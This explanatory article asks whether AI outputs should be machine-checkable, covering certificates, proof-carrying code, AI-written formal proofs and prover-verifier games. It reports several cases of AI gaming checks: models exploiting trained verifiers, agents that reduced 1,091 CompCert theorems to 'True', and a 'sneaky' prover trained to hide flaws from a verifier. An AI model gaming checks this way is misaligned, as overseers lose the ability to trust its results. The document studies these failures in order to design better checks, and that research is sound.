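# Should AI systems be required to give their output in machine-checkable form?

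## What makes an AI's output machine-checkable?

An AI system's output is machine-checkable when a program can decide whether it meets a stated condition without redoing the work that produced it. Examples range from a record with named fields that accounting software can read to a mathematical proof written so that a computer can follow each step, which is much more demanding. Most of what language models write is ordinary prose, which someone has to read to find out whether it is right. Bowers and Ludäscher's *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures* proposes requiring AI systems in fields such as law, medicine and science to supply evidence with every answer, in a form that outsiders can test without trusting the model. Whether to require this, and for which outputs, depends first on what a given check can establish.

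### Why checking can be easier than producing

Finding two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes 23 divisions if you try each prime in turn until you reach 83. Checking that 83 × 97 is 8,051 takes one multiplication. A reader may notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7² and get the factors faster, as (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), but the check is the same however the factors were found, even if they came from a lucky guess or from a system that is usually wrong.

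The gap between how hard it is to find a solution and how hard it is to check one becomes enormous for very large numbers. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, points out that internet security depends on problems whose solutions are practically impossible to find but take a split second to verify. He also concludes that an unreliable generative AI is tolerable where checking its answers is far easier than generating them.

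The factors 83 and 97 are a certificate that 8,051 is not prime. A certificate is extra data that lets a program confirm a property of an output. It is harder to certify that a number is prime, since a prime has no such factors to show. Bowers and Ludäscher asked a language model whether N = 474,397,531 is prime. The model wrote a short program that tried more than 21,000 divisors and answered yes, but a sceptic would have to trust the program. When they pressed for more, the model produced a Pratt certificate. This consists of the factorisation N − 1 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³ and a number *a* such that *a* to the power N − 1 leaves remainder 1 on division by N, and *a* to the power (N − 1)/p does not, for p = 2, 3, 5 or 251. Such an *a* exists only if N is prime, because the powers of *a* leave N − 1 different remainders that share no factor with N, and a composite N has fewer of those. Checking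 these conditions takes five exponentiations instead of more than 21,000 divisions. Finally, the model wrote out the certificate and the theory behind it for Lean, a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a formal proof.

Checking an output can be harder than producing it. Almost any programmer can write a routine that adds up a column of invoices, but confirming that it never fails can take longer than writing it. The claim covers inputs that nobody has tried, and no general procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop. Checking becomes easier again when the producer supplies a certificate short enough to test.

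### Checkers, verifiers and specifications

A checker is a program with fixed rules that accepts or rejects an output. The rules come from a specification, a precise statement of what the output must satisfy. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) splits a specification into a precondition φ(x), which the input x must meet, and a postcondition ψ(x, y), which the output y must meet for that input. For factoring, φ requires that x is a composite number, and ψ requires that y is a pair of whole numbers above 1 whose product is x.

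*Dominator Tree Certification and Independent Spanning Trees* (Georgiadis, 2012) compares three ways to gain confidence in a complicated program. The first is to prove the program correct, which may be beyond existing methods. The second is to run a checker on each result, though for some problems the checker is itself too complicated to verify. The third is to make the program supply a certificate, so that a very simple checker is enough. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes a one-page checker for one of the more complex algorithms in LEDA, a software library, and proves that the checker accepts exactly when the certificate is valid. Proof-carrying code divides the work in the same way, by shipping a program together with a proof of its safety.

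A verifier, unlike a checker, is a trained model that scores how likely an output is to be correct, and it can be wrong in ways nobody predicted. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained large models to write solutions that a smaller verifier could judge, and they define two properties that also apply to checkers. Completeness means that the verifier accepts correct outputs that are properly presented. Formally, for every problem x, the honest system's solution is correct and the verifier's score v is 1. Soundness means that the verifier rejects incorrect outputs, even those made to look correct. Formally, v is 0 for any wrong solution from any system of the same model family.

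Neither completeness nor soundness is useful alone, because a program that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound. The multiplication test for 8,051 always has both properties. Neural verifiers do not, so Kirchner and colleagues look for verifiers that accept good solutions at a high rate and make few false acceptances under a limited range of attacks. Their definition of soundness also covers only systems of the same family, so how a verifier would perform against a stronger system remains unknown.

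"Correct" here means that the output meets the specification. The specification gap is the difference between what a specification requires and what people wanted, and it can be wide even for an ordinary office task.

### Five levels of check

Suppose a company lets an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) prepare payments of up to 5,000 euros. The agent proposes to pay 4,200 euros for invoice 118. Software can check that proposal at five levels.

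| Level | What the check establishes | Invoice 118 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Form | The output parses | The proposal is a record with an invoice number, a payee, an amount and a currency, each of the right type |
| 2. References | The things it refers to exist | The ledger holds an invoice 118, and the payee is in the supplier register |
| 3. Support | Its sources support its claims | The stored invoice asks for 4,200 euros, payable to this supplier |
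| 4. Rules | The plan obeys stated rules | 4,200 is below 5,000, and the invoice is still unpaid |
| 5. Proof | The program provably meets a specification | Whatever the invoice, the payment program cannot send more than 5,000 euros for it or pay it twice |

AI companies now offer the form check as a standard feature. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a documentation page for the Claude models, explains that a developer supplies a schema, which lists the permitted fields and their types, and the system blocks any text that would violate it. The output is JSON, a plain-text format for named values, and one of the page's examples is an invoice. The schema cannot enforce the 5,000 euro limit, because the feature does not support numerical limits such as a maximum. Anthropic's helper software moves the limit into the field's description as a hint to the model, and some of the helpers check the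 finished response against it.

*When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) tested how often output that fits a schema is also correct. Four open models turned 300 restaurant requests into orders. With the schema enforced, every order was valid, but the share that was also exactly right ranged from 81.3% for the strongest model to 2.0% for the weakest. The weakest model accepted an order of satay noodles from a customer who had just mentioned a peanut allergy, an error that no improvement to the schema would have caught. The models were well behind the best of 2026 and the menu had only seven items, so the percentages don't predict accuracy in a real restaurant.

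A lookup catches a different class of error. One of Li's models accepted an order for pineapple on a burger when the menu offered none, and comparing the order with the menu is enough to prevent that. But a successful lookup is easy to overinterpret. Bowers and Ludäscher had a model turn 164 pages of briefs in a US Supreme Court case into a map of 40 arguments with 92 links between them, and then write a script to test the map. The script confirmed that every link joins two arguments that exist. A lawyer would have to judge whether one argument really answers the other, a limit noted in the model's own reply. The script also prints a message that the arguments' order in time is consistent, but the loop before that message tests nothing, so the message would appear for any map.

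Current models do worst when their claims are compared with sources. For *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema. Nearly all the answers fitted the schema, but the best score for correct values was 83.0% on ordinary text, 67.2% on text taken from page images and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. In one error, a model put "American country music artist" where the source supported only "country music artist", so the value had the right type and was in the right field but included an unsupported nationality. Some of the errors are harmless, because the strict scoring also rejected "United States" in place of "American" and correct lists in the wrong order. Strict scoring suits an invoice amount, but no fixed rule can check a sentence that sums up a contract, so a verifier or a person has to check it.

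To check a proposal against rules, a program needs it as a typed plan, which is a list of actions with declared arguments, preconditions and effects. Here the action is a payment, its arguments are invoice 118 and 4,200 euros, its preconditions are that the invoice is unpaid and the amount is within the limit, and its effect is to reduce the bank balance. Li advises that when such a check fails, the system should refuse to act and ask the user rather than repair the order itself. The check covers only written rules. If the limit applies to each payment, a supplier who wants 8,400 euros can get around it by sending two invoices.

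A proof covers every payment the program could make, while the rule check covers only one. The proof still depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for its guarantee to hold. This includes the proof assistant, the software that runs the program and the ledger that records which invoices are unpaid.

Now suppose that invoice 118 is fraudulent. Somebody set up a fake consultancy, and a careless employee added it to the supplier register. The consultancy has done no work, and its owner chose to bill 4,200 euros to stay under the limit. The agent's record still passes every check. It parses, the invoice is in the ledger, the payee is in the register, and the amount matches the document and is within the limit. The proved program then sends the money once, as specified. The company loses 4,200 euros even though every checker worked correctly, because no condition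 in the table covers whether anybody did the work. The company could also require a signed delivery note that matches the invoice. That would stop this fraud, unless the same employee signs the delivery notes.

### Where a requirement can apply

In training, developers can reward a model for output that passes a check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model trained this way on mathematics, code and logic. For mathematics problems, the model had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the known solution. For code, software ran the model's programs against prepared tests. The model also received a reward of equal weight for correct formatting. Its score on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided trained verifiers for these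 tasks because its team had seen models learn to exploit such verifiers.

Researchers also call such signals "verifiable rewards", according to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of the field. The survey also reports that for some models, random or incorrect rewards can work as well as correct ones. A better score is therefore weak evidence that the check caused the improvement. This kind of training requires that a model can start afresh, make many attempts, and have an automated process reward each one, according to Willison (2025), a software developer's blog. A requirement in training affects what a model tends to produce but does not guarantee anything about a particular output.

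At the interface, the developer who builds on the model decides whether to switch on the requirement, which then constrains each response as the model writes it. Anthropic warns that even then a response may break the schema if the model refuses the request or runs out of space, and that a value's capitalization may differ from the schema's.

The law can bind companies whether or not their customers care. According to the European Commission, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to put machine-readable marks on their systems' outputs, so that software can detect what AI has made or altered. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, though the Commission gave systems already on the market until 2 December. The marks are evidence of where an output came from, but not of whether it is true, so a forged invoice from a compliant image generator would still carry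 a valid mark. Governments required structured reports in other fields long before this.

### The answer and the reasoning behind it

A requirement on the final answer need not extend to the reasoning that led to it. DeepSeek's team required only that the first model put its reasoning between two markers, and set no rules for the reasoning itself. The reasoning was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. For the next model, the team added a machine-checkable condition on the reasoning, a reward for the share of words in the intended language, and performance fell slightly. Anthropic states in the October 2026 version of its documentation that its interface applies the schema to the final response but not to the model's thinking. A developer who adds a field for step-by-step reasoning to the schema may get a refusal.

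Bowers and Ludäscher think checks should concentrate on the answer and its evidence, because models' accounts of their reasoning often don't match the process that produced the answer. This is plainly right for 8,051, since multiplying the factors verifies the answer regardless of how they were found. Invoice 118 is harder because it passes all five checks, and the only sign of trouble might be a line in the agent's reasoning about a supplier with no earlier invoices. The company could require a "reason for payment" field, and a checker could confirm that the agent had filled it in, but an entry like "Consulting services, March" would pass.

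## How can a simple checker vouch for code from a source it does not trust?

An invoice record can pass every check and still be fraudulent, because the fraud happens outside the record. It is easier to check whether a program can read somebody else's memory, because that depends only on the program's instructions and on how the computer calls it. In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, used this fact to let an operating system run code from strangers.

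*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed that the kernel, the core of the operating system, accept any machine code that comes with a proof of its own safety. The paper tested this idea, called proof-carrying code, on packet filters, which are short routines that pick out the network packets an application needs. Filters run fastest inside the kernel, but one bad memory access there can crash the machine. Systems usually prevented this by interpreting filters written in a restricted language and checking every memory access as it happened, which was slow. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) gives the theory in more detail.

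### A proof in the same file as the program

The code consumer (here, the kernel's designer) first publishes a safety policy. The policy contains rules for turning a program into a logical formula, the axioms a proof may use, and a precondition. The precondition is what the kernel guarantees when it calls the code, for instance that a certain register holds the address of a packet at least 64 bytes long.

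A program called a verification-condition generator applies the rules, working backwards from the last instruction. At an instruction that reads memory, it adds the requirement that the address is readable. At a branch, it adds one requirement for each way the branch can go. When it reaches the first instruction, it has a single formula, VC₀. The producer must prove that the precondition implies VC₀ for all possible contents of the registers and memory.

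The producer may find this proof by any means, and puts it in the same file as the machine code. The consumer runs the generator again on the code it received, and a small checker confirms that the enclosed proof proves the resulting formula. Once the proof passes, the code can run any number of times with no further tests. The same scheme could cover an AI agent's planned action, with the proof attached to the plan.

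The consumer recomputes the formula from the code it receives, so a producer cannot get a bad program accepted by attaching a good program's proof. The bad program yields a different formula, which that proof does not match. Tampering in transit goes undetected only if the altered code still satisfies the policy. A digital signature does not give this protection, because an honest author can sign a faulty program.

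Necula and Lee wrote their proofs in a typed language, designed so that a proof is valid if its types match. Checking a proof is then much like how a compiler checks that a program never adds a number to a name. Their checker was about five pages of C code.

According to Necula, the consumer has to trust only the checker and the soundness of the safety policy. That still requires the policy's rules to describe the processor correctly, the generator to apply them correctly, and the kernel to satisfy the precondition. If the rule for one read instruction did not require the address to be readable, any program could use that instruction to read any memory and still have a valid proof. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues built a minimal checker to limit how much must be trusted. The consumer does not have to trust the producer, the compiler or the software that finds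 the proof.

For their experiments, Necula and Lee wrote four packet filters by hand in assembly language, and also a checksum routine with a loop. They ran the programs on a workstation with a 175 MHz processor.

| Program | Instructions | File, with proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all internet packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| Accept packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
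| Accept packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| Accept packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |
| Checksum, with a loop | 39 | 1,610 bytes | 3.6 ms |

The proofs of the filters were about three times as large as the code. The ratio was higher for Necula's 1997 example, a routine that sums a list. Course slides on *Proof-Carrying Code* give 60 bytes of code, 420 bytes of proof and a checking time of 1.9 milliseconds. Each filter's proof had to be checked only once, and the filters then ran about ten times as fast as interpreted ones. The port filter had made up for its checking time after 1,200 packets, little more than a second of traffic on the university's network. Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times as long as checking it.

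### A loop that reads an array

Consider a routine that adds up an array *a* of *n* numbers:

```
total = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    total = total + a[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The precondition is that the cells a[0] to a[n − 1] are readable. The generator cannot simply work backwards through the loop, because it has no way to know how many times the loop will run. The producer therefore has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. Here 0 ≤ i is enough. The generator cuts the loop at that point and asks for a proof of three things, for all integers i and n:

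1. At the start, 0 ≤ 0.
2. At the read, if 0 ≤ i and i < n, then 0 ≤ i < n.
3. For the next round, if 0 ≤ i and i < n, then 0 ≤ i + 1.

Each of these needs at most one line. The second condition ensures that a[i] is a readable cell. On a real processor, a number that grows too large for a register wraps round, so the proof must also show that i + 1 does not. This follows because i + 1 is at most n, which already fits in a register.

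If the test is instead `while i <= n`, a common mistake, the read condition becomes "if 0 ≤ i and i ≤ n, then 0 ≤ i < n". This is false when i = n, because n is not less than n. For an array of three numbers, the loop reads a[3], a fourth cell past the end of the array that may hold someone's password.

The producer might try to fix the proof with a stronger invariant, 0 ≤ i < n. The read condition then holds, but the next-round condition requires i + 1 < n, which fails at i = n − 1. No other invariant will work either, because the program reaches the top of the loop with i = n. Any true invariant must allow that value, and the new test lets it through to the read.

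Programmers still prove conditions of this kind. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Jonathan Protzenko of Google proved that an array read in jxl-rs, software for JPEG XL images, always stays within bounds. The code does not check the index when it runs, so without the proof its users would have to trust the programmer.

### What the proofs cost

The producer does nearly all of the work in this method, and for a long time few producers could manage it. Necula and Lee's filters contained no loops, and their theorem prover, which they called "admittedly a toy", still needed help with facts of arithmetic. For the checksum routine they had to write the invariant by hand. No algorithm can find a proof for every safe program. A producer who gets stuck can add a run-time test, such as a comparison of i with n before each read, but this gives up some of the speed that made the method attractive.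 Necula doubted that the approach would scale to realistic programs, and hoped that compilers would one day produce the proofs as they translated the code.

The most famous verified programs took years of work. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the assembly code it produces behaves as the C source allows. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CompCert's first verified version took about three person-years, spread over five years, and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Rocq. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that the seL4 microkernel, a very small operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines of C, needed roughly 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That comes to about 500 lines of C per person-year.

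*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) puts the usual ratio of proof to code at between 3:1 and 10:1, so seL4 needed an unusual amount of proof even for the field. Because proofs took so much work, people verified kernels, compilers and cryptography, and shipped almost everything else unproved.

Machine learning made slow progress on this at first. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that a 2020 system proved 19.4% of 501 theorems from CompCert, and a 2024 system proved 48.3% of a smaller selection.

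### Code, specification and proof

*AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, distinguishes three artifacts. The code is what runs, the specification states what the code must do, and the proof shows that the code meets the specification.

The code, the proof and the specification can each fail separately. If the loop runs to n, the code is wrong and no proof exists. If the loop is right but the producer offers only i ≤ n as the invariant, the proof fails because the invariant doesn't rule out a negative i, and the checker rejects a safe program. The specification can also be too weak. The policy above requires only that reads stay within the array, so a routine that returns 0 without reading anything would satisfy it.

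In the spring of 2026, models were still far better at writing code than specifications or proofs. VeriContest, published that May, is a benchmark of about a thousand competitive-programming problems in Rust. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the scores of GPT-5.5, the best of the ten models that VeriContest's creators tested. On a first attempt, the model wrote working code for 92.18% of the problems but an adequate specification for only 48.31%. Given both the code and the specification, it found a proof for 13.95%. It produced all three from the English description for 5.29% of the problems.

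### How far AI has removed the cost

VERINA, released in 2025, is a set of 189 programming tasks in the proof assistant Lean. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model in VERINA's original evaluation proved 4.9% of the tasks on a single try. For the vericoding benchmark, also from 2025 and with 12,504 tasks, Tan gives success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Differences in how much of the proof the author must write probably explain part of the spread. Dafny and Verus pass routine logic to an automatic solver, so the author mainly supplies hints such as loop invariants, whereas in Lean the author has to write much more of the argument.

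The choice of tasks also mattered. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that the nine models tested had together solved 12.9%, 25.4% and 44.2% of the tasks in three groups from the Lean part.

Later systems scored far higher than these figures. Ganguly and colleagues list a 2025 result in which a system from the company Harmonic proved 84.7% of the VERINA tasks. The score rises to 96.8% when it includes disproofs, which show that a program does not meet its specification. By October 2026, almost all of VERINA and three other benchmarks had been solved.

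| Benchmark | Earlier score | Score by October 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA, 189 tasks | 96.8% (2025) | 100% | Ganguly and colleagues |
| AlgoVeri, 77 tasks | 62.3% | 100% | Ganguly and colleagues |
| NTP4VC, 600 conditions | 3.0% | 99.5% | Ganguly and colleagues |
| VeriContest, 1,007 problems | 13.95% | 100% | Serbanuta and colleagues |

Ganguly and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon Web Services, let a general-purpose Claude model split a proof among many copies of itself, using more than 300 for the hardest proofs. The model is not allowed to change the statement it has to prove, and Lean checks the finished proof. Their scores also count disproofs, which made up nine of the 597 results on NTP4VC.

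Serbanuta and colleagues, at the verification company Asymptotic, had Claude Opus 5.5 prove all 1,325 theorems they derived from VeriContest. This took about 35 hours and cost $1,792, with a median of $1.20 per proof.

The comparison with 13.95% favors the newer model, because its agents could submit a proof up to 40 times and read Lean's error messages between attempts, while GPT-5.5 had one attempt. The company therefore also ran the benchmark's own task, in Verus, on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. Opus 5.5 proved 18 of them on the first attempt and 49 within ten. It may have seen the published Verus proofs in training, but no Lean proofs of these theorems existed for it to be trained on.

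Many statements in harder tests still go unproved. Ganguly and colleagues had AI write new specifications for Rust programs that solve LeetCode problems, translated the programs into Lean, and gave their system 30 minutes for each statement. It proved 52.7% of the 2,000 statements, with the rate falling from 66.7% on easy problems to 37.6% on hard ones. Some of the unproved statements may be false, since an AI wrote them and the system could neither prove nor refute them.

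Benchmark tasks are short functions, so a kernel is a better test of whether verification still takes as much work as it used to. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that runs on several processor cores at once, with the help of AI agents. Its programmers had not designed its 6,657 lines of C and assembly code with proof in mind. The verification took 102 days, including the time to build the method, and exposed 11 bugs, some of which could crash the kernel.

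Like Necula, Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved a theorem about the compiled machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Their proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of the kernel. It would have been impractical for any team to write that much by hand, but the length matters little when agents write the proof and Rocq checks it, and neither researcher needed to read it.

Other projects were similarly fast. *SafeJIT* (2026) reports that agents guided by one researcher wrote a JavaScript engine and a proof of its machine code, with the first version taking about ten working days. Wang and colleagues used agents directed by one expert to translate the core of CompCert from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. Those six weeks can't be fairly compared with the three person-years the original took, because the agents had existing work to translate, but they still had to reconstruct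 the proofs in a different logic. Only three of the expert's 1,071 interventions supplied technical direction.

People still supply most of the plan. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the layers of the xv6 proof, and their prompts were about three times as long as their paper. When Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify part of Move, a language for smart contracts, he needed 27 working days instead of an estimated five to six months. But Lean's developers (2026) note that new proof strategies still required human insight, and that one of these strategies, for reasoning about function calls, took two days. All of these people are experts who chose their own projects, and people seldom publish failed attempts.

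Human attention has also moved from proofs to the statements being proved. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) directed agents that built and verified a chain from application code down to a processor in five weeks. No human reviewed the proofs, and Hickey spent his own time on statements and designs. Someone still has to check the statements. In the first audit of the CompCert translation, reviewers found that agents had reduced 1,091 theorems to "True", which anyone can prove.

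### Which properties people can specify

Specifications work best for properties with a mathematical definition, such as array reads staying in bounds, arithmetic never overflowing or a program always finishing. A specification can also define exactly what a function must return. In one VeriContest problem, the function must reverse the digits of a 32-bit integer, or return 0 if the reversed number does not fit in 32 bits. The specification defines the correct answer for every possible input.

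The method also suits access rules. Amazon's developers have a Lean model of Cedar, their language for such rules. According to de Moura, the model is about a tenth the size of the production code, and the developers compare the two every night on about 100 million random tests. The proofs are about the model, so the evidence that they apply to the program customers use comes from testing.

Such statements have to be read closely, as the xv6 theorem shows. It guarantees that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can output only "hello world" or one of a list of permitted errors. A machine that printed nothing would also satisfy this, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run the kernel and see that it does print. The theorem doesn't guarantee that every process eventually makes progress or that no process can leak data to another, though logicians know how to define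 both properties. It does protect the kernel from unverified programs, much as Necula and Lee wanted for packet filters. A user can run any such program in a sandbox, and the kernel stays safe whatever the program prints.

The tools also lack support for some features of ordinary software. Serbanuta and colleagues had to rewrite parts of 27 problems before they could translate them. They replaced a floating-point square root with a whole-number version, and hash tables, a standard way to look things up quickly, with plain lists. Ganguly and colleagues also left out hash tables, along with programs that keep information from one call to the next. Both are common in business software. These limits come from the translation from Rust to Lean rather than from logic, since CompCert's proofs cover floating-point arithmetic.

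People want many things from software that nobody has stated precisely. An online shop can prove that its program never submits the same order for payment twice, but not that its search results are useful or that customers will understand the returns page. It could specify and prove a more precise property, such as "every result contains the search term", but that wouldn't prove the results are useful.

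Even a property with an exact definition is easy to leave out of a specification. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote security software in which a transposed key derivation passed every proof obligation. Stating a property can also take experts a long time. Tan recalls that a team of mathematicians needed a month to state the key intermediate theorem of one project in Lean, before anyone could begin to prove it. Serbanuta and colleagues took their specifications from the benchmark. They do not yet know how far their results will carry over to their customers' code, for which someone has to write the specification from scratch.

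## Can a model be trained to explain its answers so that a weaker checker can verify them?

A proof assistant can check only statements in a formal language, but people do most of their reasoning in ordinary words. In one school problem from the experiments of Kirchner and colleagues, Tom and Jerry want to paint rooms with a total area of 1,150 square feet and split the bill equally. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50, so they need three gallons and each pays $75. One model wrote a tidy solution that divided 1,150 by 400, got 3.25 instead of 2.875, rounded up to four gallons, and gave each person's share as $100.

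A calculator program would catch that division. It would miss a solution whose arithmetic was correct but used the wrong quantities, say by leaving out Jerry's bedroom, because the mistake would be in translating the English into arithmetic. No fixed rules cover that step in general, so the checker has to be a trained verifier, which a well-written wrong solution can fool. Researchers have therefore tried training two models against each other, so that the verifier gets better at spotting bad solutions while the other model learns to write good ones clearly enough for a much weaker model to check.

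### A game with an untrusted prover

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) takes the idea from interactive proofs in complexity theory, in which a powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a limited but trusted verifier. In the paper's game, both are neural networks. The verifier is rewarded for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover is rewarded whenever the verifier answers yes. The prover therefore helps the verifier when the true answer is yes and misleads it when the true answer is no.

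In one task, a grid of 10 × 10 red and blue cells contained a single plus sign, and the question was whether it had a particular color. The prover saw the whole grid, but the verifier could process only part of it, so the networks learned a protocol in which the prover sent coordinates for the verifier to check. If the grid held a plus of the right color, the prover sent its position. If not, the prover sent the position of the most similar patch, and the verifier looked there and answered no.

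Anil and colleagues also trained a verifier with a prover that always argued for the truth. They then froze this verifier and the one from the game, and went on training each one's prover to get a yes whether or not the claim was true. The verifier trained with the truthful prover accepted every false claim, because it had learned to accept the prover's arguments without checking them. The verifier from the game rejected all or nearly all of the false claims.

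The game works when the verifier commits to a strategy first, without seeing the question, much as Necula and Lee's kernel publishes its safety policy before anyone submits code. Anil and colleagues proved that with this order, the players reach an equilibrium exactly when the verifier's method is complete and sound. If the prover commits first instead, the verifier can adapt to the prover's strategy and use any information in the messages, including information that exposes false claims, so the prover does best by sending messages with no information. If the verifier sees the question before choosing its strategy, it can choose to give the right answer to that question, and it learns nothing about checking.

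### Helpful and sneaky solutions

Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, extended the game from small puzzles to written solutions of school mathematics problems. Their prover chooses its own answer, so it can no longer just argue for yes. One language model plays two roles, according to its instructions. In both roles it should write a solution that the verifier accepts, but the solution should be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. The researchers tell the sneaky prover to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, and warn it of negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious.

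Let h(x) be the helpful solution to problem x and s(x) the sneaky one. Let c(x, z) be 1 if solution z ends in the right answer and 0 otherwise, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1. Completeness means that c(x, h(x)) = v(x, h(x)) = 1 for every x. Soundness means that, for every sneaky prover of the same model family, v(x, s(x)) = 0 whenever c(x, s(x)) = 0.

The value of c depends only on the final answer. A solution that reaches $75 through two errors that cancel out counts as correct.

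The verifier's reward is

R_V = −½ E[ℓ(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] − ½ E[ℓ(v(x, s(x)), c(x, s(x)))]

where E is the average over problems and ℓ is a loss that is zero when the score equals c and positive otherwise. The verifier thus does best by giving 1 to correct solutions and 0 to incorrect ones, whichever role produced them. The prover's reward is

R_P = ½ E[r(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] + ½ E[r(v(x, s(x)), 1 − c(x, s(x)))]

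The second input of r is 1 if the solution suits the role, meaning a right answer from the helpful prover or a wrong one from the sneaky prover. Any solution that suits its role must get a higher reward than any solution that does not, and among those that suit their role, a higher score must bring a higher reward. In one version that Kirchner and colleagues tried, the reward is the verifier's score if the solution suits the role and −2 if it does not. With made-up scores, the rewards for the paint problem would be as follows.

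| Role | Answer | Verifier's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | $75 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Helpful | $75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Helpful | $100 | 0.9 | −2 |
| Sneaky | $100 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sneaky | $75 | 0.9 | −2 |

The solutions in the top two rows are both correct, but the verifier is more likely to accept one of them. The difference between these rows trains the helpful prover to write more clearly.

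In each round of training, the verifier first learns to score correct solutions higher than incorrect ones, using solutions from the starting model and from the provers of all earlier rounds. The prover then trains against this new verifier by reinforcement learning, which makes solutions that earn high rewards more likely. Both models go back to their original weights at the start of each round, so the rounds differ only in the solutions the verifier learns from. The prover and the verifier never train on the same problems.

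The flaws that got past the verifier became harder to see over the rounds. An early sneaky solution to a problem about exam times added 45 and 90 to get 110, converted three hours to 150 minutes, and subtracted 110 from 150 to get 33. The paint solution, whose only error was one wrong division, came from a later round.

The reward in the table did not work well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly drifted into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart by style without following the mathematics. A reward that gives a flat penalty to any solution with a below-average score, whether or not its answer suits the prover's role, worked better. Under this reward, a small model trained to tell the two provers apart could do so easily in the early rounds but hardly at all in the last.

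Kirchner and colleagues also proved a theorem like the one from 2021. If the verifier commits first, an equilibrium exists exactly when completeness and soundness hold. If the verifier gave a wrong solution a score above zero, the sneaky prover could raise its reward by switching to that solution, and the verifier would incur a loss. The verifier would also incur a loss if it gave a low score to a correct solution from the helpful prover. Neither can happen at an equilibrium where the verifier has no loss.

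The theorem assumes that the provers can be any fixed mapping from problems to solutions, but language models choose their words partly at random and can represent only some of these mappings. The proof also assumes that the verifier's loss at equilibrium is zero, which is hard for a small network to achieve. No known training method is guaranteed to find an equilibrium. So the rewards have the right target, but only experiments can show how close training gets to it.

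### What people could judge in 45 seconds

As a baseline, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to give correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. The solutions later became largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right answer.

The researchers measured legibility by asking 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were valid, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. They dropped four contractors who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements. The contractors could reliably tell the correct solutions of the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, from its incorrect ones. They became slower and less accurate on solutions from the prover trained for correctness, especially on problems the prover could not reliably solve.

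The prover-verifier game avoided this. With each round, the helpful prover solved more problems, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's and more often correct. But it solved only 60% of problems, compared with 80% for the prover trained for correctness alone, according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. It is separate from any accuracy a model loses by having to answer in a set format.

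The 20-point gap is a rough measure of how much accuracy is lost by training for legibility. Part of it depends on when training stops, because the correctness-only prover was more legible at earlier, less accurate stages, and Kirchner and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose a stopping point. They also did not let their prover reason privately before writing its solution, so it had to find the answer and explain it in the same text.

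The verifier's size also mattered. Verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's training compute gave similar results, but training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth. One solution from that run, to a problem about a father's age, repeatedly says it will define some useful concepts and ends with a total of 385 dollars, when the correct answer is 45. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, and the solutions were accurate but hard to read.

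Poor training settings may explain these failures, but Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very weak verifier may be unable to follow the solutions at all, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. If they are right, a rule that named one standard verifier for all AI systems would stop working as the systems grew larger.

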